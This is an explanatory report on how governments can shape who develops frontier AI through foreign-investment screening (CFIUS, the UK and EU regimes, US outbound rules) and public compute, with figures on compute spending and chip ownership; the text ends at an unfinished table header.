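# Investment screening and public compute as ways to govern who develops advanced AI

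## What are the two levers, and why might they work?

Investment screening is government review of who may invest in a company, usually on grounds of national security. Public compute is computing power that a government owns, part-owns or pays for, and makes available to chosen users. Governments were reviewing foreign purchases of ports and weapons makers, and building supercomputers for physicists and weather forecasters, long before the AI industry existed. These practices have become tools of AI policy because training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now takes so much money and so many specialised chips that only a few developers can do it. A government that influences who gets the money or the chips may therefore influence who those developers are, and perhaps how they work.

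### From money to chips to models

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, chips process text, images and other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Developers design the model, train it, and refine it with further, usually much cheaper training. They then deploy it to users, and each run of the finished model is called an inference.

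Training is the most demanding step of development in compute, a word that covers both computing power and the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. Roughly:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a round figure for modern hardware, would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 of them working together would take about twelve days.

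Developers need more money because training compute has grown faster than computing power has become cheaper. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that training compute was doubling roughly every six months, or quadrupling every year. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, or grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Developers made up the difference, a factor of about three a year, largely by paying for more chips. Spending has kept rising since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

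The final training run is only part of such a bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer with just enough chips for one large training run would therefore have far fewer than the leaders.

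In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon was to put in $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of inference compute from Nvidia, so two of the three largest investors were also suppliers. The round closed at $122 billion. Private investors already attach conditions to money on this scale, since $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). By November, Deutscher (2026) had reported a further round in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

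Cloud companies also raise money to build the computing capacity that developers rent. Oracle announced in November 2026, after a $20 billion raise, that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Developers, in turn, commit to payments years ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported $542 billion to $567 billion in future commitments, based on the company's prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud services alone, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips included. The totals depend on what they include, but each is more than a university or most governments' research budgets could cover.

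### Who owns the chips

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips a company owns is a poor measure of its compute. Analysts instead count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on rated speed, and actual performance varies with the task.

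Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that own and rent out computing power on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Meta, unlike the others, has no cloud business and uses its chips itself.) Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Epoch AI based these estimates on chip makers' disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. They do not capture every owner, and the Chinese figure leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out smuggled chips, though smuggling on the scale reported so far would not come near to closing the gap.

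The two best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, owned very little of the compute they used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's central estimates, which both have wide margins of error. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its work depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also warned, as Forlini reported, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, investors, competitors and customers, and could put their own needs first. It has begun leasing data centres of its own to reduce this dependence.

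There is probably enough hardware in the world for another frontier developer. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the total is around 20 million, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together at fewer than 4 million. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, search features and other companies' cloud work. A new developer lacks the money to outbid the current users, or an owner willing to supply the hardware on other terms.

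### What each lever does

Investment screening acts at the first stage, when AI developers raise money. In inbound screening, a government reviews foreign investment in domestic companies. It can clear a deal, block it, or clear it under binding conditions called a mitigation agreement. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does these reviews. In outbound screening, a government limits what its own investors may fund abroad. Either kind can remove a source of money or attach conditions to it. Inbound screening could reach only part of OpenAI's $122 billion round. *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (Tarre, 2026) lists MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, among the firms that led the round with Japan's SoftBank. But Amazon and Nvidia pledged about two-thirds of the money, and a law on foreign investment does not apply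 to them because they are American.

Public compute adds a new supplier of access to AI chips alongside the existing ones. This supplier answers to voters or ministers and doesn't need to make a profit. The United States and the United Kingdom each have an AI research resource, and the European Union has its EuroHPC supercomputers. A government can build machines like these or buy time for its researchers on a commercial cloud. Either way, it decides who gets access and on what terms. It could, for example, set stricter conditions for users who want the most compute. Public computing capacity is small compared with private capacity, which limits how much these terms can affect AI development at the frontier.

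### Four aims, and where they collide

Governments use these levers to pursue at least four aims: denying capability to rivals, making their own country less dependent on others, widening competition among developers, and making development safer. Official statements tend not to distinguish between these aims, as though a policy that served one would serve them all.

Much of investment screening aims at denial. Keeping a rival state's money out of domestic AI companies may keep its agents away from the technology, but foreign investors are also a source of funds independent of the hyperscalers. A rule broad enough to exclude SoftBank from OpenAI's round would have left $92 billion, of which Amazon and Nvidia had pledged $80 billion. Nobody has proposed such a rule for a Japanese investor, but the example shows how a measure against foreign influence can give a few domestic companies more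 control.

National independence conflicts with getting compute quickly to people who have none. Sastry and colleagues observe that the fast way is to hand out credits for existing clouds, which requires no new institution and uses the cloud companies' expertise. It also strengthens those companies. The United States may tolerate or even welcome that, since the companies are American. A European government that does the same widens access at home but relies more on foreign suppliers.

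More competition may mean more developers who could make a dangerous mistake or have a dangerous model stolen. If each additional frontier developer adds a large risk, a single well-guarded project would be safer than ten rivals. Sastry and colleagues raise this possibility without endorsing it, and also give the counterargument that several groups trying different approaches to safety may learn faster than one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

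The goal of safety can also conflict with the goal of denying rival states the means to develop advanced AI. One proposal, often called "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, is for many countries to build a joint AI project with a shared computing cluster. Members could watch one another's investment and halt together if one of them saw a danger. This works best if the members include geopolitical rivals, as the International Space Station's do, but a policy of denial would withhold chips, money and knowledge from those same states.

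### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for governing AI through its hardware, by comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. But compute is physical, and large clusters of chips draw enough power to be noticed. Their owners can shut users out, and inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is also extremely narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

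The paper argues that these properties could help a government do three things better. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, by changing who has compute. This is broader than the usual meaning in public computing, where allocation refers to the rules and decisions for sharing a machine among applicants. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations, in the simplest case by cutting off an offender's access to chips.

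Public compute fits the scheme easily, and the paper treats the American research resource as a model case of allocation. Screening fits less neatly, but a filing shows the government who is funding whom, a blocked deal changes who can pay for chips, and a mitigation agreement creates obligations that officials can enforce. Screening is weaker at excluding developers. Any investor's money buys the same chips, and there are far more willing investors than makers of advanced chips, so a developer that loses one backer may well find another. Public compute has a similar gap, because an applicant turned away from a government's machine can still rent elsewhere if it can pay. Neither lever alone gives a government anything like the control over compute that the physical properties of chips would in principle allow.

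The framework also presents an argument without testing it. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which such policies would affect, and they disagreed about which measures, if any, were desirable. They call allocation "a blunt tool" because it requires officials to know in advance which projects will be beneficial and which harmful. They also warn that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever holds it. Restriction also gives its targets a reason to find other suppliers. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales. But China's share of world compute fell, and the country had been working towards its own chips well before the controls, so the episode isn't clear evidence for or against restriction.

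Even if every measure worked as designed, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Many others will later be able to do what only a frontier developer can do this year, using chips that no government tracks. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and argue that governments should direct the largest computers towards developing defences, for example in cybersecurity and against biological threats, before the corresponding dangers become cheap to create.

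## How does a government review foreign investment in an AI company?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in US companies. Its other members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices. The committee may consider only a transaction's effect on national security. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) implemented a 2018 reform, and since then CFIUS has reviewed some small stakes in sensitive companies as well as takeovers.

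In a hypothetical case, a sovereign wealth fund wholly owned by a foreign government buys 5% of an American frontier developer. At first it only holds and votes its shares. A year later it negotiates the right to send an observer to board meetings and to receive technical information about how the developer trains its models. These new rights change the legal position of the stake, even though its size stays the same.

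### Foreign persons and control

A foreign person is a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of these controls, even if that entity is registered in the United States. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware chip company, to give up assets it had bought for $2.9 million in 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, explains that HieFo counted as foreign because a Chinese citizen controlled it. The fund in the example is foreign, and so is any American shell company it might buy through.

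*§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), sets no minimum shareholding for control. It defines control as the power to decide "important matters" at a company, whether or not the holder uses that power. These matters include selling the main assets, choosing new lines of business, appointing senior managers and setting the policy for confidential technical information. In one of the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the shares has control because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor with 9% has control because it can also veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its other rights are ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to block a sale of all the company's assets.

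So the fund's 5% stake could amount to control if it came with certain veto rights, though it has no such rights at either stage of the example. CFIUS also considers whether several foreign holders act together or belong to the same state, so three funds owned by one government could not count on avoiding the control test by buying 5% each.

### Stakes that fall short of control

Below control there is a category that the regulations call a covered investment. According to the text in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the target must be a sensitive business and the investor must gain at least one of the following:

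- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to it, or the right to send an observer;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

While the fund is passive, it gains none of these, and CFIUS has no power to review its purchase. In a closely parallel official example from the federal regulations, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a foreign company that buys 7% of a sensitive business on the open market, purely as a passive holder, has not made a covered investment. The price is irrelevant, even though 5% of OpenAI would cost more than $60 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November, which is more than any single investor pledged to the company in February.

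Under the definition that FindLaw reprints, an investment is passive only if the investor has no purpose other than passive investment and does nothing inconsistent with that purpose. A fund might have trouble showing this if its government was also negotiating to host the developer's data centres. But the rules do little to limit influence that doesn't depend on a legal right. For example, a developer that expects to need more money next year has reason to please a shareholder who can supply it.

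The fund could also invest indirectly as a limited partner in a venture fund, supplying money without managing it. In an example from the eCFR, a foreign limited partner sits on the venture fund's advisory board but does not make a covered investment, because the board does not control the venture fund's decisions and the partner gets no information from the company and has no say in its affairs.

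If the developer is a sensitive business, the fund's investment becomes a covered investment once the fund has either the observer or the technical information.

### Which AI companies are sensitive?

The regulations call sensitive companies TID US businesses, after technology, infrastructure and data. The definition of critical technologies, which CFIUS reprints in its annual report for 2025, draws on existing control lists and has no separate entry for AI. It covers weapons, certain goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" under export control. A developer has a critical technology if it makes something on those lists, regardless of how capable its models are.

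Since January 2025 the lists have included an entry for the weights of advanced models, but its legal status is uncertain. The entry comes from the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the GAO (Congress's audit office), the rule requires a licence to export the most advanced models' weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the revoked executive order of 2023. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, and so are closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. In May 2025, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the Commerce Department instructed its officials not to enforce the rule. A year later the GAO decided that this instruction was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury,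 another law firm, concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it.

On paper, a developer with a closed model above the threshold probably makes a critical technology, if the export control rests on one of the grounds that the CFIUS definition accepts, such as regional stability. But nobody enforces that control, so the developer's lawyers have to decide how seriously to take it. Even without that control, the developer may count as sensitive because it holds personal data about its users. Chris Pilkerton, who leads CFIUS at the Treasury, told a conference in June 2026 that AI was entering almost every product and was hard to look at alone. MLex (2026) reported that his concerns included models trained on personal data and the data centres behind them. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises on CFIUS cases, told MLex that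 agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, received the greatest scrutiny.

### Filing, and the clock

Most filing is voluntary, with two exceptions. Filing is compulsory when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor and the investor acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Compute Law Blog puts the threshold for the investor's stake at 25%, far above the fund's 5%. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must also file if the company would need US authorisation to export its critical technology to the investor, even if the investor is an existing shareholder acquiring new rights. Whether the fund must report its observer therefore depends on the export rules for its home country.

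A compulsory filing is due thirty days before the deal completes. In guidance reproduced by Covington (2023), the Treasury dated completion from the first transfer of any shares, so splitting the deal in two does not postpone the filing if the parties agreed on the later rights from the start. If the fund had arranged for its observer at the outset, with the right suspended until CFIUS had finished its review, it would have had to file thirty days before buying its 5%. If it did not negotiate the observer until a year later, it has to report the new rights.

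Parties often file voluntarily because CFIUS normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared, unless someone gave it materially false information or broke the conditions. Deals that were never filed lack this protection, and HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call them in for review never expires. HieFo had not filed. In 2025 officials found thousands of unreported transactions that might have been relevant, investigated 90 of them, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings.

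The parties can submit a short declaration or a full notice. The table gives the legal time limits and what happened to filings in 2025, according to CFIUS.

| Stage | Time limit | Filings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11; the parties withdrew one |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | 207 |
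| Investigation, if CFIUS needs more time | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114, with eight extensions |
| Decision by the president | 15 days | 2 |

A declaration saves time only if CFIUS clears the deal on the basis of it. If CFIUS asks for a full notice after thirty days, the parties have lost a month. If it reaches no conclusion, they may close the deal but have no protection from a later review. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) therefore advises parties to file a full notice from the start when the ownership or technology is complex or timing is important. A state fund that wants technical information from a frontier developer seems to be such a case.

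Difficult cases also take longer than the limits suggest. When the parties and the committee cannot agree on conditions in time, the parties usually withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51. The clock also stops whenever the agencies run out of funding. Government shutdowns stopped it on active cases for more than 120 days in total, and the official averages exclude those days.

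### From risk to conditions

During the review, officials analyse threat, vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines threat as a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm, and consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability. By these definitions, a serious risk needs all three. A hostile investor in a bakery, for example, would have little to exploit. The published framework contains no scores or weights. Officials must have credible evidence and find that other laws would not deal with the problem adequately.

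The threat from the fund depends on its government and that government's ties to other countries. Even an ally's fund might cause concern if it also had a joint venture with a Chinese AI company, since the committee looks at ties to third parties. The vulnerability is considerable, because an insider could copy a frontier developer's weights and training methods. The consequence would be what a foreign army or intelligence service could do with those weights and methods.

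CFIUS has published a matrix of eight risk categories with sample remedies, and this kind of risk falls under technology transfer. Officials could require the developer to keep protected technology on separate systems, restrict the fund's communications with staff, and admit outside auditors and government inspectors. Perhaps the most likely agreement is that the fund gives up its right to technical information and its observer leaves the room when the board discusses unreleased models. Alternatively, the fund might give up both the information and the observer seat and go back to being a passive investor.

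Such conditions can change how a developer works. Separate networks, access controls and regular audits would help protect model weights from theft by anyone, not just the foreign shareholder. But CFIUS can legally impose conditions only to address risks that arise from the transaction. If a new model would be just as dangerous without the fund's 5% stake, CFIUS has no evident basis for using the deal to demand safety tests or a limit on training compute. A developer that takes no foreign money, or only passive foreign money, does not face these conditions.

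### How cases end

CFIUS clears the great majority of the transactions it reviews. In 2025 it cleared 67% of all transactions within the first 30 days of a declaration or 45 days of a notice, not counting days when the government was shut down. It cleared 15 notices, or 7%, under mitigation agreements. The committee counts conditions on 25 notices, about 12%, when it includes interim measures, conditions on abandoned deals and presidential orders. A&O Shearman's *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026) puts the share of notices with conditions at 21% for 2023 and 9% for 2024. Conditions have therefore become much rarer since 2023, but whether the share rose or fell after 2024 depends on which measures are counted.

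Deals that CFIUS cannot accept seldom reach the president. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals after the committee found no adequate remedy or proposed one that they refused. They abandoned another three for commercial reasons. Presidents issued decisions on only nine of the 2,263 notices filed in the ten years through 2025. Four of those nine came in 2024 and 2025, after three years with none.

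At the end of 2025 the government was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits during the year, about half the 79 that Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists for 2024. CFIUS also imposed five penalties in 2024. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) puts their total at nearly $88 million, including $60 million for the telephone company T-Mobile. For 2025 the committee lists no fines, only two formal findings that parties had failed to make a required filing. Fewer visits and no fines could mean better compliance or weaker supervision, and these figures don't show which.

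CFIUS's published figures do not show how screening has affected AI. The committee sorts companies by conventional industry codes, under which a frontier developer might be a software publisher, a research service or a data processor, and the law requires it to keep individual filings confidential. The breakdown by country is a little more informative. Investors from China appeared in the most notices in 2025, with 33, but that count includes refilings. When each deal is counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada accounted for the most. MGX, which helped to lead OpenAI's funding round, is based in the Emirates.

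### The fast track

A scheme for investors who regularly go through review began with the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that President Trump issued in February 2025. The policy directs officials to restrict Chinese investment in strategic sectors and to make review easier for investors from allied and partner countries who can show that they are independent of foreign adversaries. It also favours simpler mitigation agreements.

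The Treasury's answer to the second part is the Known Investor Program, in which investors would give officials detailed information about themselves before they file a deal for review. CFIUS began a pilot with some of its most frequent filers in May 2025 and asked for public comment in February 2026. The programme should start in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

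Eligibility for the CFIUS Known Investor Program would depend on an investor's record with the committee and its links to sanctioned parties and "Adversary Countries", not on a list of countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Diaz Trade Law's *CFIUS Looking to Fast Track Transactions* gives one threshold as at least three earlier filings. A large Gulf fund could meet that easily, but would then have to show its distance from China. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) makes clear that members would get no promise of approval and no exemption from filing. The questionnaire is also longer than the ordinary one. The legal time limits would not change, so any gain would have to come from fewer questions and fewer refilings.

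There is a good case for fast reviews, because most filings turn out to be harmless and officials who must ask a familiar investor the same questions each time have fewer hours for unfamiliar ones. Investors also value predictability. Meridian International Center's *How the United States Is Modernizing Investment Security for the AI Era* summarises a July 2026 briefing where speakers from government and business argued that early consultation lets companies build safeguards into a deal before they sign it. Slow screening may also push AI developers that cannot wait towards American hyperscalers, whose money needs no review, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

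Vetting an investor in advance, however, covers only one of the three parts of the risk analysis. The questionnaire helps officials assess the threat, but the vulnerability and the consequence depend on the target, and at a frontier developer both may change with each new model. In its Federal Register request for comment, the Treasury acknowledged that efficiencies must not reduce the committee's ability to find and address risks. The Meridian speakers also noted that governments now have to judge how a technology may develop long after they approve an investment. Yet if CFIUS clears the fund's observer this year, it cannot ordinarily reopen the matter because the developer's next model is far more dangerous, unless a mitigation agreement provided for that. A policy of fewer and simpler agreements makes such a provision less likely.

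### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law would treat the fund differently at almost every step. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government when its stake crosses 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company active in one of 17 sectors, and it covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. AI is one of the sectors, so the law defines it, unlike in the United States. The definition covers technology that enables a machine to perceive its environment through data, to interpret the data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and to make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The company must also be developing it for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. General-purpose chatbots aren't on that list, but a frontier developer whose models can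 find weaknesses in software would probably qualify through cyber security. In July 2025 the government consulted on revising several sector definitions, including the one for AI.

With a 5% stake, the fund would not have to notify the British government, even after it got its observer. Ministers can still call in a stake too small to require notification if it gives material influence over a company's policy. They normally have up to five years after the deal to do so, whereas CFIUS has no time limit. They can also review access to the technical information, because the Act covers assets, including source code and algorithms. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that this applies even when an investor gains only a right to use an asset. When deciding whether to call in a deal, ministers consider the target, the acquirer and the acquisition itself, which K2 Integrity likens to the American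 factors of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

In the European Union, each national government decides whether to allow a foreign investment. Under a 2019 regulation, member states exchange information about these investments and the European Commission can give an opinion, but the regulation did not require states to screen investments at all. A buyer could therefore look for a member state that did not screen. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement that requires every member state to screen investments in a common minimum set of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. National governments will still make the final decision, and they must apply the new regulation starting eighteen months after it enters into force.

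## How do rules on investing in foreign AI developers work?

CFIUS and its European counterparts screen incoming foreign investment. Since 2 January 2025 the United States has also restricted what Americans may invest in Chinese AI companies, through the Outbound Investment Security Program. Lawyers sometimes call it "reverse CFIUS", as in the title of Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), but the resemblance is slight. Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules ban an investment, require them to report it or leave it unrestricted, and no committee reviews each deal.

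The outbound programme can only affect which Chinese developers get American money. It also has no equivalent of CFIUS's mitigation agreements, so it gives the US government almost no say in how those developers train or secure their models.

### From an executive order to an act of Congress

Some members of Congress have wanted limits on outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. President Biden created the first general programme by executive order on 9 August 2023. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern, which means the government may bar or monitor American investment in its technology companies. It covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

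As the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) recount, the order also described "intangible benefits" that come with American money and help companies succeed. A well-known venture capital firm can give a start-up advice, a reputation, and introductions to staff, customers and other investors. A Chinese start-up that can get cash from its own government may value these more than an American investor's money. This concern helps explain why the rules are strict about venture capital and lenient about shares bought on a stock exchange.

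Biden acted under a law that gives presidents economic powers in an emergency. The Treasury proposed rules in June 2024, completed them in October and put them into force in January 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026). But a president can revoke an executive order, as happened to the October 2023 order on AI. Congress gave the programme a firmer basis on 18 December 2025, when it enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defence bill.

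The Act added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies the rules cover, and it added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries. Skadden expected adding these countries to make little difference, because sanctions already kept most American investors out of them. The Act also lets the Treasury add more technologies and authorises $150 million to carry out the programme, according to a summary on Mondaq.

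Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the 2025 rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by 13 March 2027. Covington (2025) read the Act as mainly "locking in the core" of the existing programme while leaving the executive branch discretion to change it. The Treasury used that discretion in October 2026, when it proposed replacing the present limits on AI investment with a near-total ban.

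### Who is bound, and which investments count

The rules apply to US persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A foreign company does not become a US person merely by having an American subsidiary.

An American firm cannot avoid the rules by investing through a foreign company it controls, because it must take all reasonable steps to stop that company from making a banned investment. Dechert notes that US persons also may not knowingly direct a deal by a foreign investor that would be illegal for an American. An American partner at a London venture fund would therefore have to stay out of the fund's decision to back a Chinese developer of military AI, though the fund could still go ahead.

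The rules apply only if the target of the investment is a "covered foreign person". Broadly, this means a company that does one of the listed kinds of work and is based in China, organised under Chinese law or at least half owned by Chinese persons. The current rules also cover some parent companies elsewhere, if they get more than half of their revenue or profit from such businesses, or do more than half of their spending through them.

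The Treasury's final rule, the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists the transactions that count:

- buying shares, or a right to acquire shares later, such as a convertible loan;
- lending on terms that give the lender something like an owner's rights, for example a share of profits or a board seat;
- setting up a new business in China, or a joint venture anywhere with a Chinese partner, to do the listed work;
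- putting money into a foreign fund that the investor knows is likely to invest in these Chinese sectors, if the fund then does so.

An ordinary purchase of goods or services is not on this list. An American company may pay a Chinese developer to use its model, and those payments help fund the developer's next model, but the company has not made an investment.

The exceptions mostly protect passive investors. Americans may buy publicly traded shares on any country's stock exchange, as well as units in index funds and mutual funds. They may join a private fund as limited partners if they commit no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in its contract not to use their money for a covered deal. These exceptions no longer apply if the investor gains rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities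 exception and the COINS Act* (2026) describes seven further answers about the details of the rules, which the Treasury published in December 2025.

The exception for traded shares is large, though it may supply less capital than it seems to. When an American buys existing shares in a Chinese AI company on an exchange, the money goes to the seller. The company benefits indirectly, through a higher share price and easier fundraising later.

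Other exceptions let an American buy out all the Chinese owners of a business and employees accept shares as pay. The Treasury can also exempt a deal that it finds to be in the national interest, which is the closest the programme comes to case-by-case review. Under the COINS Act, investors will be able to request an advisory opinion on a doubtful deal before they sign. The Treasury may publish some of these opinions without names.

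An investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing a deal that is legal but reportable. The Treasury does not approve the deal, and hearing no objection does not protect the investor as a CFIUS clearance would. Whether an investor has broken the rules depends partly on what it knew, or would have known after a reasonable and diligent inquiry, so it cannot plead ignorance if it never asked about a developer's military customers. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the Treasury can force the investor to sell.

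### The AI tests in force

The *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, as recorded in ETO AGORA, prohibits investment in a company whose work poses a "particularly acute national security threat". For AI, the rules define this threat through tests of purpose and size.

The tests of purpose concern military use, government intelligence and mass surveillance. A table by Pillsbury shows that Americans may not invest in a company developing an AI system that is designed exclusively for one of these uses or that the company intends for one of them. If the system is designed for one of these uses among others, but the company does not intend it for that use, the investor only has to report the deal. Investors must also report deals with companies whose systems are meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses) or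 the control of robots.

The tests of size use training compute. There are three thresholds:

- above 10²³ operations, the investor must report the deal;
- above 10²⁴ operations, the deal is illegal if the system was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins;
- above 10²⁵ operations, the deal is illegal whatever the system is for.

The rule counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer does not avoid it by training with simpler arithmetic. The Treasury chose the thresholds after consultation. In 2024 it considered levels including 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, according to LexBlog.

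If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the round figure used earlier, 100 chips would reach the lower general threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about twelve days. Reaching the higher threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time would take 10,000 chips. The higher threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ that Biden's AI order used for American developers, and it matches the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

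Although these thresholds apply to individual models, the ban covers the whole company. If a Chinese technology group has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an American may not buy a private stake in the group, even if the money is for another project.

### The proposal to ban investment in any AI developer

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury published a draft that would replace these tests. Under it, Americans could no longer invest in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system". They would also lose the option of making certain AI investments as long as they report them (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

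The new name is misleading because the draft uses "superintelligence" to mean AI, while most writing on AI uses it to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to use the new term. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

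The category is very wide. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) concludes that it includes anything that runs on a model, from agent software to industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The current definition of an AI system, reprinted by CustomsMobile, is nearly as wide. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and any software or hardware that operates even partly by using one. The breadth matters less now because the tests of purpose and size exclude most systems. Without them, the definition alone would determine which companies Americans may fund.

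The table compares the two sets of rules for a Chinese company in which an American wants to buy a private stake.

| What the company develops | Rules in force | October 2026 proposal |
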